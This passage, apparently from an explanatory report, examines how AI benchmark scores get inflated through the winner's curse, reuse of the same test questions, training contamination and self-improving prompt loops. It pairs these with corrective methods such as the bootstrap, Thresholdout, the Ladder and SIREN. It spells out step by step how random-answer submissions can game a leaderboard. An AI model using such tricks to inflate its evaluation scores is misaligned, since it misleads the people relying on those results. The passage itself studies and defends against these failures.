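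Hu and Tang give an exact formula for this connection. When someone picks the best of several candidates on fresh questions, the winner's score is inflated on average by (1 − reliability ratio) × (the standard deviation of the measured scores) × (the number of standard errors from the table of equally good options). In the earlier example with a reliability ratio of 0.8, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The best of ten such candidates scores about 3.4 points above the group average, and a fifth of that advantage, 0.7 points, is luck. With 4 points of noise instead of 1, the winner scores 6.9 points above average, and 5.5 of those points are luck.

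The winner's curse would inflate the highest score even if nobody cheated and each developer's model took a secret test only once. Cheating can add to the inflation, for instance if a developer trains a model on the test questions, though keeping the questions secret helps prevent this. Selective reporting also adds to it. A developer who privately tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the best result has already gained up to 1.54 standard errors before the model joins the leaderboard.

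### Measuring the inflation on a real leaderboard

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the inflation on public AI leaderboards, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. (SOTA stands for "state of the art", the usual claim for a new top score.) The copy of that leaderboard used in the paper, from February 2026, had 173 entries, each combining a language model with agent software.

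They used a method called the *m-out-of-N bootstrap*. A bootstrap treats the existing tasks as a stand-in for the whole population of tasks and draws new samples from them, to see how the results might have varied. For SWE-bench Verified it works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each of the N = 500 tasks and a column for each of the 173 entries.
2. Draw m = 268 rows at random, putting each row back after drawing it. Whole rows keep every entry's result on the same task together, which preserves the correlation between them.
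3. Rank the entries on these 268 tasks. Take the winner's score on them and subtract that same entry's score on all 500.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a 268-task test is noisier than a 500-task one.

This gives an estimated inflation of 1.12 points for first place. Two entries shared first place with 79.2%, so Xu and colleagues averaged the corrections for first and second place and subtracted that average, 0.9 points, from both scores, leaving 78.3%. They corrected every other position the same way, because luck also affects who comes second or fifth.

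Drawing fewer than 500 tasks helps with near-ties. Suppose two entries are equally good but one happened to lead by a point. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws 500, would treat that point as a real advantage and let the lucky entry win too often, so it would underestimate the inflation. Smaller samples are noisier, so they reshuffle the near-ties, but samples that are too small also hide real gaps. Nobody has a rule for the ideal size. Across the sizes that Xu and colleagues tried, the correction for first place ranged from 1.12 to 1.91 points, and they reported the smallest correction.

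### How uncertain the ranking is

In the same 5,000 samples, the two leaders finished first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed entry did so 26.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues also give each entry a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of its results. The range is 1st to 6th for the two leaders and 5th to 21st for the two entries tied for 9th place.

They then group entries into tiers. Starting from the top, an entry joins the current tier as long as the ranges of all its entries share at least one rank. The first tier contains 13 entries, all of which could plausibly have finished 6th. With more cautious ranges, at 95% instead of 80%, it grows to 24.

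The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. This is a good reason to doubt that each record-holder was better than the last, but it doesn't show that the seven increases were luck. The estimate is for the leaders in the 2026 copy, not for each earlier record. The earlier records were probably inflated too, so part of the error cancels when one record is subtracted from the next.

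Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 14 benchmarks, including tests of customer service (Tau2-Bench), instruction following (part of LiveBench) and requests from real users (WildBench). Six of them show the range:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction (points) | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 | 1 |
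| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |

The correction exceeded 1 point on 7 of the 14 tests, and the top tier had more than one entry on 12. The two largest corrections come from tests with only 50 tasks, though the number of tasks isn't the only factor. Tau2 Telecom and Tau2 Retail have the same number of tasks, but the Telecom leader is well ahead of its rivals and close to 100%, which leaves less room for luck to raise its score.

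When models are closely matched, adding tasks shrinks the inflation in the highest score at the same rate as the standard error. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce this inflation to half a point, and about 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

### Does the correction work?

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into two random halves. They ranked the models and calculated the correction on one half, then scored the same models on the other half, which hadn't been used to choose the winner. They did this 200 times per benchmark and averaged the error in the winner's score. The mean size of that average error across the 14 benchmarks was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. Both figures are larger than they would be for the full benchmarks, because each half has fewer tasks.

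The method failed on some benchmarks despite its average result. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the error from 1.96 points to 0.18. But on LiveBench instruction following, the corrected score was still 3.2 points too high, and on Tau2 Airline it was 1.6 points too low. On Tau2 Telecom, the correction turned a score that was only 0.2 points too high into one that was 0.4 points too low. This is consistent with a weakness Xu and colleagues acknowledge, that the method can overcorrect when one model is clearly ahead.

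They also ran simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew every true score. The correction cut the average inflation of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical size of the error fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 because most of the ordinary noise remained.

A version of the correction that pulls scores towards the group average did much worse, leaving 1.10 points of inflation. This is probably because it estimated the spread of true scores from all 173 entries, which differ enormously, and so treated the test as highly reliable. The test is much less reliable among the leaders, whose true scores are close together. Brennan's objection that a corrected score depends on the comparison group therefore matters in practice here.

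The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that the pool of models is fixed. SWE-bench Verified may not meet the first assumption, since its 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from a project vary together, the correction for first place hardly changed (1.16 points instead of 1.12), but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. This test is rough because there are so few projects, but it suggests that the count of 13 is less reliable than the 0.9 figure. The second assumption fails if developers study earlier results before deciding what to submit.

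### Is the top scorer still the best choice?

The top scorer is still a buyer's best bet if all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the models. *The optimizer's curse* makes the same point, that a decision can be good even when the estimate of its value is too optimistic.

Even when picking the top scorer is better than choosing at random, its reported lead can be badly wrong. Xu and colleagues simulate two models with true scores of 50.0% and 50.5% and independent results on 500 tasks. The better model wins about 57% of the time, but the winner's measured lead averages about 2.6 points, five times the true gap. The distortion can be milder on a leaderboard with shared tasks, because the scores of rivals near the top are inflated too. After correction, the SWE-bench Verified leaders' advantage over fifth place falls only from 2.4 points to 2.1.

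The model with the highest score may not be the best choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true scores in a group of models average 60%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Model A scores 70% on a test of about 60 tasks, where the noise has a standard deviation of 6 points. Model B scores 67% on about 1,000 tasks, where it is 1.5 points. The reliability ratios are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so the best estimates of their true scores are 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 62% for A and 60 + 0.8 × 7 = 65.6% for B, and B is the better choice.

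Smith and Winkler recommend choosing by corrected estimates like these. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that this does at least as well on average as choosing by raw scores, provided the buyer knows the spread of true scores. Ben-Haim asks where that knowledge would come from, which is a fair question for a new kind of model with no track record. A buyer who assumes too wide a spread will correct too little, and some of the inflation will remain.

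Switching costs can also change the decision. Suppose a company knows from long experience that its current model has a true score of 77%. The best of several rivals scores 79%, of which 1 point is probably inflation. Switching would cost $15,000 a year, and each extra point is worth $10,000 a year. The measured scores imply a gain of $20,000, but the likely gain is only $10,000, which is less than the cost of switching, so the company should keep its current model.

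Instead of estimating the inflation, the company could test the winning rival again on fresh, equally representative questions. The new score is unbiased because its errors didn't influence the choice. If the company has a fixed number of questions, holding some back for the retest leaves fewer for the first comparison and makes it more likely to pick the wrong rival. The company also has to avoid using new scores to choose again. If it retested three equally good finalists and took the highest new score, that score would again be too high, by 0.85 standard errors on average if the errors were independent.

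## What happens when the same test questions are used again and again

Most teams look at their test scores, change a prompt or a training setting, and run the same questions again. This is called *adaptive reuse*, because earlier results on the questions influence what the team tests on them next. In theory, it can produce far larger errors than the inflated top score a developer gets by using the results once to pick the best of several finished models. However, it has done surprisingly little harm on some of the most heavily reused tests.

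### Why the usual error range stops applying

The standard error formula assumes that the questions had no influence on the system under test. If a team finishes a model before anyone runs the test, the choice of questions is as likely to raise its score as to lower it. But when the team revises the model in response to its scores, it tends to keep changes that happen to suit those questions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) therefore recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

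Testing many systems on the same questions increases the likely error only modestly if the team chooses them all in advance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses a standard bound for this case. If a team fixes k submissions before seeing any results, the chance that at least one measured score on n questions is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × e^(−2ε²n). For a 500-question test and 95% confidence, the bound on the error is about 6 points for one submission and 10 points for 500. The proof adds up each submission's chance of a large error, which requires that the test questions had no influence on any submission. This condition fails when a submission depends on earlier scores.

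### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

Blum and Hardt show how badly the ordinary error range can fail with an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions. The attacker doesn't need to read the questions:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the sets kept.
4. Submit these majority answers.

Each set that scored above 50% is right slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote increases that small advantage. If three independent voters are each right 52% of the time, their majority is right 53% of the time. On a 500-question test, the random sets that pass step 2 average about 51.8% correct, and the majority vote of 250 such sets is right on about 71% of the questions.

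| Random submissions | Best single submission, on average | Majority vote | Majority vote on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 60% | 50% |
| 500 | 57% | 71% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 58% | 87% | 50% |

The second column shows the ordinary winner's curse, which levels off quickly. The majority vote's score keeps rising even though the attacker has learned nothing about the subject. Only the last submission depends on earlier results, so one adaptive step is enough to push the score far outside the 10-point bound.

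When k submissions to a test of n questions are fixed in advance, the largest error grows roughly as √(log k / n). Under this attack, the error grows as √(k/n) until the score gets close to 100%. Increasing the number of submissions from 500 to 1,000 while keeping the same error bound requires about 7% more questions if the submissions are fixed in advance, but twice as many under the attack.

This can happen without anyone cheating. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine on data with 10,000 variables, none of them related to the label the analyst wanted to predict. The analyst looked for variables that seemed to predict the label in the training data, used a held-out set of 10,000 examples to confirm them, and combined the best 500 into one classifier. The classifier was over 63%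 accurate on the same held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

### Two ways to reveal less about the hidden questions

In both examples, every exact score tells the analyst a little about the hidden answers. One remedy is to collect a fresh test set each time, which soon becomes expensive. Dwork and colleagues instead propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, also known as the *reusable holdout*, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For each model that the analyst wants to check, it does the following:

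1. Calculate the model's score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, report the training score.
3. If they differ by more, report the held-out score with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a model scores 80% in training and 78% on the held-out data, Thresholdout reports 80%, and the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If a model scores 90% and 79%, Thresholdout reports a score near 79% and uses up one unit of the budget. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their noise experiment with Thresholdout, the analyst's classifier no longer overfitted the held-out set. In a second experiment, where 20 variables did carry information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

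Thresholdout can answer an enormous number of queries as long as few of them reveal overfitting, but its proven guarantee requires a lot of data. Dwork and colleagues' formula requires almost 14 million held-out examples to keep the error on 100 queries below 10 points, with a budget of 10 and 95% confidence. They used much looser settings in their experiments and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. Thresholdout is a sensible precaution for a test with 500 questions, but it provides no useful guarantee at that size.

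Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, is designed for leaderboards, where only the best score so far matters. It publishes a new score only if the score beats the previous best by a set step. Suppose the step is 2 points and the best score so far is 70%. If a submission scores 71.6%, the leaderboard returns 70%. If the next one scores 72.8%, the leaderboard rounds the score to the nearest multiple of 2 points and publishes 72%. A later submission at 73.5% also gets 72%, because it beats the published best by less than 2 points.

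With a 2-point step, the published score can rise at most about 50 times, no matter how many submissions arrive, so the leaderboard's whole history contains little information about the hidden answers. The random-answer attack also becomes less effective, because each new record is harder to beat by luck than the last. Only about log k of the k random submissions produce a new score that the attacker can use.

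Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows at most as (log k / n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n questions. This bound is far smaller than √(k/n) when there are many submissions, but halving it takes eight times as many questions. They also give a version that doesn't require choosing a step size. In this version, a new submission must beat the best previous one by one standard error of the paired difference.

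With this protection, developers get less feedback. A team that makes five real improvements of half a point each may see no change until their total exceeds the step. The Ladder also requires knowing who is submitting. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), if one participant holds several accounts, the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

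### Why years of reuse did little harm to ImageNet and Kaggle

Researchers had been reusing the same image-recognition tests for about a decade, so many expected the published scores to be badly inflated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new versions of two tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran a wide range of old and new models on the new versions.

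Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Chance can't explain this, since the new ImageNet test had 10,000 images and a 95% range of at most 1 point either side. The drops could come from overfitting through reuse of the old images, but the new images might also be slightly harder, which would lower the scores even of models that had never benefited from reuse.

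To tell these explanations apart, Recht and colleagues compared the models with each other. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so overfitting should have inflated their scores the most, and they should have dropped the furthest. They dropped less. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the highest-scoring model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The general relationship was:

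new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A 10-point gain on the old test therefore corresponded to a gain of about 11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues also nearly recovered the original scores by choosing only the easiest new images, which supports the view that the images caused the difference in scores.

The argument is indirect. If better models also handle harder images better, that advantage could hide a small amount of overfitting. The order of the models hardly changed overall, but it did change among models with similar scores. The two models that had scored 82.9% and 82.5% both scored 72.2% on the new images, so a buyer choosing between them would have learned little from the original gap.

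Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, divides each hidden test set into a public part and a private part. Participants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and Kaggle uses the private part once, for the final ranking. This allows a cleaner comparison because both parts come from the same source, so a difference in difficulty can't explain a gap in scores. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two sets of results in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had found the same in one competition on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The leading entries there did slightly worse on the public part than on the private part, but the difference was small enough to be due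 to chance.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls these findings surprising, but there are several plausible explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that an analyst who uses the test only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another explanation, that when two models give nearly the same answers, testing the second reveals little that the first did not. ImageNet also has a thousand categories to choose from, and *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a theoretical result that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many.

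### Does this reassurance extend to small language-model tests?

ImageNet and Kaggle are strong evidence that the worst case is not the usual case, but weaker evidence about language-model tests with 50 or 500 questions. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) observes that test sets in machine learning typically have at least ten thousand items, so ordinary sampling error is of little concern. Both error formulas that apply to an ordinary leaderboard, √(log k / n) and √(k/n), give an error 4.5 times as large for 500 questions as for 10,000, and nearly 8 times as large for HumanEval's 164 questions. Overfitting too slight to notice on ImageNet could easily decide the order of the leading models on a small test.

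The random-answer attack needs questions that can be guessed, so it suits yes-or-no tests and, to a lesser extent, multiple choice. Coding tests are harder to exploit through scores alone, because random text almost never fixes a bug, and an attacker can't take a majority vote over fifty different programs for each question without knowing which ones work. A developer can still tune prompts and tools to the test's mix of tasks.

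Perhaps the largest difference from Kaggle is that a program can make the changes. A Kaggle participant thinks for a while before each submission, while a program that searches for better prompts can try hundreds of versions in a night and keep any that gain half a point. Many of those versions will behave alike, which limits the harm, but the program may keep gains that a person would consider too small to believe.

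*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* examines automated searches for the best settings for a learning method. A longer search can choose settings that do worse on new data than ones it had already found, which the paper calls overtuning. About 40% of the searches showed at least some overtuning. These searches involved conventional learning methods, so the percentage would probably be different for prompts. Still, the finding suggests that a team shouldn't use the ImageNet result to justify running a search program on a small test.

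### Testing private variants before publication

Unpublished results can also make a leaderboard misleading. Singh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let a few large developers test several private variants of a model and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4.

With 27 equally good variants and independent errors, the winner's curse would add about 2 standard errors to the published score.

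The leaderboard's operators replied that they had been open about pre-release testing, and that a developer who runs more tests than a rival isn't treating the rival unfairly. They also objected to simulations in which all the variants were equally good, because real variants differ and testing helps a developer find the one that people like best.

Both sides can be partly right. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants and the noise each have a standard deviation of 5 points, so the reliability ratio is 0.5. The winner's measured rating will be about 14 points above the average variant's. Half of that lead is real and the rest is luck. The reply is a good defence of the 7 real points but doesn't justify publishing the 7 that come from luck. The operators could remove those by basing the published rating only on votes cast after the developer has chosen a variant.

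This is mostly a problem of selection rather than reused questions, because visitors to Chatbot Arena keep writing new questions. It becomes adaptive if the developer uses the votes on one batch of variants to design the next. Fresh votes would still confirm that people prefer the resulting model, but not whether it has become more useful or only better at pleasing these voters. That is a question about what the leaderboard measures.

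### Questions that a model saw in training

Adaptive reuse can inflate scores even on questions that nobody outside the test organisation has read. In *training contamination*, by contrast, the questions or their answers appear in the text used to train a model, and the model may then reproduce a memorised solution instead of working it out.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of software task, and its training data contained the solutions to 100 of a test's 500 tasks. If it reproduces all of those solutions, it scores 100% on those tasks and 60% on the rest, for a total of 68%. The extra 8 points are a bias, and they appear the first time anyone runs the test. The Ladder would still publish the 68%, since it only limits what developers learn from scores.

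SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable to contamination because its tasks come from public software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending the test, saying that it was "increasingly contaminated" (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training.

The audit also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks OpenAI examined, which models often failed, had tests that rejected correct solutions. These roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every task correctly but was marked wrong on all 82 would score about 84%. Faulty tests lower the scores of models that work out correct solutions themselves, while a remembered solution is likely to pass, so a higher score near the top of the leaderboard could mean better programming or better memory. Epoch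 AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

None of this shows that adaptive reuse inflated the scores. Developers have certainly used the test many times, but the audit covered the tasks and what models remembered, not the effect of repeated tuning. Recht and colleagues treat training on the test set, or contamination, as the extreme form of adapting to it. That is reasonable for their purpose, but anyone choosing a remedy needs to treat the two separately. Limiting the number of submissions or hiding small score changes helps against reuse but not contamination. Keeping the questions secret prevents contamination but only slows reuse. New questions written after the model's training ended help with both.

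A replacement test soon raises the same questions. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor, but later noted in an audit of that test that leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Real progress, tuning to the test and contamination would all raise scores, so we can't tell from the increase alone how much each contributed.

### SIREN: reporting a score after a search

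A team that lets a program search for prompts still has to report a score for the result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a procedure for this called SIREN, which starts when the search has ended:

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that the search produced.
2. Take a separate pool of questions, which the search never used, and split it at random into two halves.
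3. Score every prompt on the first half and give the better ones more weight.
4. Score every prompt on the second half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with ten different splits and average the results.

Within each split, SIREN chooses a prompt using one set of questions and scores it using another. It calculates a 95% range without rerunning the search by randomly reweighting the questions and estimating how each one affects both the choice and the score.

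Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice test. They used eleven open models, four limits on the length of the search, and two search methods, random search and DSPy, a tool that automatically improves prompts. That makes 176 combinations. They compared SIREN with simply reporting the shortlist's highest score on the same pool. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

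| Subject and search method | Highest score | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

In 21 of 44 cases using random search in mathematics, the highest score correctly indicated whether the search had beaten the default prompt. SIREN was correct in 42 of the 44.

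These results depend heavily on the reference value, which assumes that the developer will choose a prompt at random using SIREN's weights. In these experiments, the weights were nearly equal. If one prompt scores 40% and another 30%, SIREN gives them weights of 52.5% and 47.5% and reports about 35%. A developer who uses the better prompt wants to know whether its 40% score is accurate, which the 35% figure doesn't show.

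Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% in mathematics with the default prompt. After the shortest DSPy search, the best prompt on the shortlist also scored 19.6%, while SIREN's estimate was 16.2%. The conclusion from SIREN that the search made performance worse is correct for a developer who picks from the shortlist almost at random, but could well be wrong for one who uses the top prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also measured each method against its own target, which is how well whatever that method would deploy performs on fresh data. The average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both gave the right verdict in 165 of the 176 cases. Most of the difference in the table therefore came from assuming different ways of choosing a prompt, and very little came from inflation.

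The comparison covers only the final choice from a shortlist, because both methods relied on questions that the search had not used. Scores on the questions used for the search could be inflated by much more, and any fresh pool of questions would remove that inflation.

A developer could give the top prompt more weight in SIREN, which would bring the method's target closer to normal practice, but SIREN's statistical guarantee relies on weights that change smoothly. In simulations with nearly tied prompts, coverage of the 95% ranges stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with smooth weights but fell to 89.8% when a single winner was picked in each split.

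The guarantee also applies only to a frozen shortlist, and Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended searches to future work. If a team reads SIREN's result, resumes the search and reports a new score on the same pool, it is reusing that pool too.

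## Systems that keep any change that scores better

Some AI systems improve themselves by trial and error. A program proposes changes to the system, scores each changed version on a set of questions, keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current version, and repeats. Developers use these loops to edit the instructions given to a language model, the notes an AI agent keeps between tasks, or the software around a model. Researchers call the usual rule, which accepts any higher score, *greedy acceptance*.

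It is tempting to think that such a loop can only go up:

1. The loop replaces the current version only with one that scores higher.
2. A version that scores higher is better.
3. Some of the proposed changes are real improvements, and the loop will find and keep them.
4. Therefore the system will keep improving.

Step 1 is true by design. Step 2 would also be true if scores had no error, and the system might then stop improving but could never get worse. Real scores have errors, so a worse version can score higher and replace the current one. Step 3 depends on how good the proposals are and on whether the current version got a lucky score that keeps better versions from replacing it.

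### Most proposed changes are harmful

Hu and Tang studied loops in which a Qwen model, one of Alibaba's open language models, rewrites its own instructions. In each round, or *generation*, the model sees its current instructions, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new sets of instructions. The loop scores them on the same selection set in every generation, and the best set replaces the current one if it scores higher. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The starting instructions were one sentence long, such as "Classify the question."

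In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on 600 held-out questions to measure how good it really was. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites were better than the one-sentence original. In later generations, only 4% to 39% of candidates were better than the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average candidate was 0.2 to 13.5 points worse.

When most candidate changes are harmful, there are many chances for noise to make a bad one score better. Suppose a change makes a system 4 points worse, and the standard error of the comparison is also 4 points. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the developer sees an average gain of 2.1 points instead of the true loss of 4.

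### How much luck the best candidate carries

Hu and Tang split the measured gain of a candidate k over the incumbent into three parts:

measured gain = Δₖ + c + ηₖ

Δₖ is the candidate's true gain. The error c is the same for every candidate in a generation, because the loop compares them all with one incumbent on one set of questions. If those questions are unusually hard for the incumbent, every candidate looks better than it is. The error ηₖ is specific to each candidate. Across candidates, the true gains have mean μ and standard deviation s, and the errors ηₖ have standard deviation e_η. The model assumes that the true gains and both kinds of error follow bell curves and are independent.

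As on a leaderboard, the shared error can't change which candidate wins. The differences that decide the winner have a standard deviation of σ = √(s² + e_η²) and a reliability ratio of h² = s²/σ². On average, the best of K candidates measures σκ above the average candidate, where κ is 1.03 for four candidates and grows slowly with K. By the earlier formula for the winner's curse, its gain over the incumbent is overstated by an average of

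(1 − h²)σκ

plus the average of the shared error, which is zero on fresh questions.

For example, suppose the average candidate is 9 points worse than the incumbent (μ = −9) and the true gains have a standard deviation of 7 points. These values are close to those Hu and Tang found for their smaller model on TREC after the first generation. Suppose also that the selection set has 16 questions, which gives the shared and separate errors a standard deviation of 6 points each. Then σ = √(49 + 36) = 9.2 and h² = 49/85 = 0.58. The winner of four candidates scores 9.5 points above the average candidate, of which 5.5 points are real and 4 are luck. On average, it appears 0.5 points better than the incumbent but is actually 3.5 points worse, and a greedy loop would keep it about half the time.

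With 256 questions, both errors shrink to 1.5 points and the luck in the winner's lead to 0.3 points. The best candidate then scores 1.6 points below the incumbent on average, close to its true deficit of 2 points.

If every candidate is equally harmful, the system can decline steadily even though every accepted change scores better. Suppose each candidate is 2 points worse than the version it would replace, and the loop draws 16 fresh questions in each generation, with the same errors as before. The loop will accept a harmful change in about 70% of generations, so the system will lose about 14 points over ten generations.

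The formula describes the best candidate before the loop decides whether to keep it. Scores overstate the gains from accepted changes by more, because the loop discards winners with unlucky scores. Hu and Tang allowed for this when they checked the model against the first generation of their main runs. With 16 questions, the model predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. With 64 questions, it predicted 3.8 points, and the observed average was 3.2. The predictions were close on average but less accurate for particular tasks. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the model predicted 7.0 points and the observed overstatement was 12.9, though from only four accepted changes.

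### How large a gain is worth accepting

If small measured gains are often false, a loop could demand a larger one. For a single candidate, the best guess at the true gain is μ + h²(measured gain − μ). Here h² = s²/(s² + e²), and e² is the variance of the whole error in the measured gain, shared and separate. The guess is above zero only when the measured gain exceeds

τ* = −μe²/s²

In the 16-question example, e² is 36 + 36 = 72, so the threshold is 9 × 72/49, or about 13 points. Each question is worth 6.25 points, so a candidate would have to get at least three more questions right than the incumbent. With 256 questions, the threshold falls to 0.8 points.

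Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is ideal only if the average proposal is neither helpful nor harmful. If most proposals help, as the first rewrites on TREC did, the formula gives a negative threshold, and even a candidate that scores slightly lower than the current version is probably better. If most are harmful, the threshold is positive. It rises with the noise, and also as the candidates become more alike, because a high score among near-identical candidates is mostly luck.

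An ordinary significance test does not account for the quality of the proposals. At the usual 5% level, it requires a gain of about 1.645e, which is 14 points with 16 questions and 3.5 points with 256. In this example, that threshold is about right for the 16-question set but more than four times too high for the 256-question set.

The simple threshold assumes that candidates' errors are independent. When several candidates share the incumbent's error, the full rule also depends on how well the whole generation scored. Both versions maximise the expected gain from the next decision only. They also need values for μ and s, which a developer can learn only from earlier runs with many held-out questions.

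### Lock-in: when a lucky version is hard to replace

The formulas above assume that every generation is scored on new questions, but most loops reuse one selection set. A version that scored high by luck then keeps that score, as the summarising team's instructions kept their 74. Later candidates have to beat the inflated score, so some that are actually better may be rejected. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*.

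By generations 11 to 20 of Hu and Tang's main runs with 16 selection questions, the incumbent's score was inflated by 13.6 points more than the starting instructions' score. A candidate whose score was not inflated by chance would have to be almost 14 points better than the incumbent just to tie. With 256 questions, the extra inflation was 1.7 points.

It is less clear that lock-in keeps out real improvements, and Hu and Tang do not isolate its causal effect. Each candidate is a rewrite of the incumbent, so both may get the same questions right by luck, which would cancel out when their scores are compared. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out questions, the share of candidates that appeared to beat the incumbent fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20. Lock-in would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of good proposals.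 The share of candidates that were truly better by more than 1.8 points fell almost as fast, from 32% to 2.3%.

Lock-in may even help when most proposed changes are harmful, because it can block some of them, as a deliberate threshold would. In one small trial on TREC with 64 selection questions, Hu and Tang compared drawing new questions in every generation with reusing the same ones. Over three runs, the loops accepted 33 changes with new questions, 39% of them harmful, and 16 with reused questions, 25% of them harmful. The final real gain was 14.4 points with new questions and 21.3 with reused ones.

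Three runs are weak evidence, and the runs with fresh questions also had fewer valid candidates to choose from. Still, comparing the incumbent with the candidates more fairly doesn't guarantee a better final system if most of the candidates are worse.

### The pre-registered study

Hu and Tang pre-registered their main experiment, writing down the design and five hypotheses before the first run. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and selection sets of 16, 64 or 256 questions. Each combination of model, task and set size had eight runs with different random seeds. The examples of failed questions came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set made the scores more precise without giving the model more to learn from. They measured the real gains on a new set of 600 held-out questions.

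The results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points, were:

| Model and task | Final inflation, 16 questions | Final inflation, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score on the selection set was too high by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. With 16 questions on Banking77, a developer who watched only the selection set would have seen the score rise by 12.5 points. The model's real accuracy ended 0.6 points lower than it started, a difference small enough to be chance.

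Using more questions to select changes clearly increased the real gains on TREC. On GSM8K the increase was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, so it could easily be due to chance. Precise scores help a loop choose good proposals only if the model writes some good ones.

Hu and Tang also tested three stricter rules for accepting changes. The first was a significance test, and the second was a Bayes rule based on the reasoning above, with μ and s taken from earlier runs. The third, select-then-confirm, picked the best candidate on half of the selection questions and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half.

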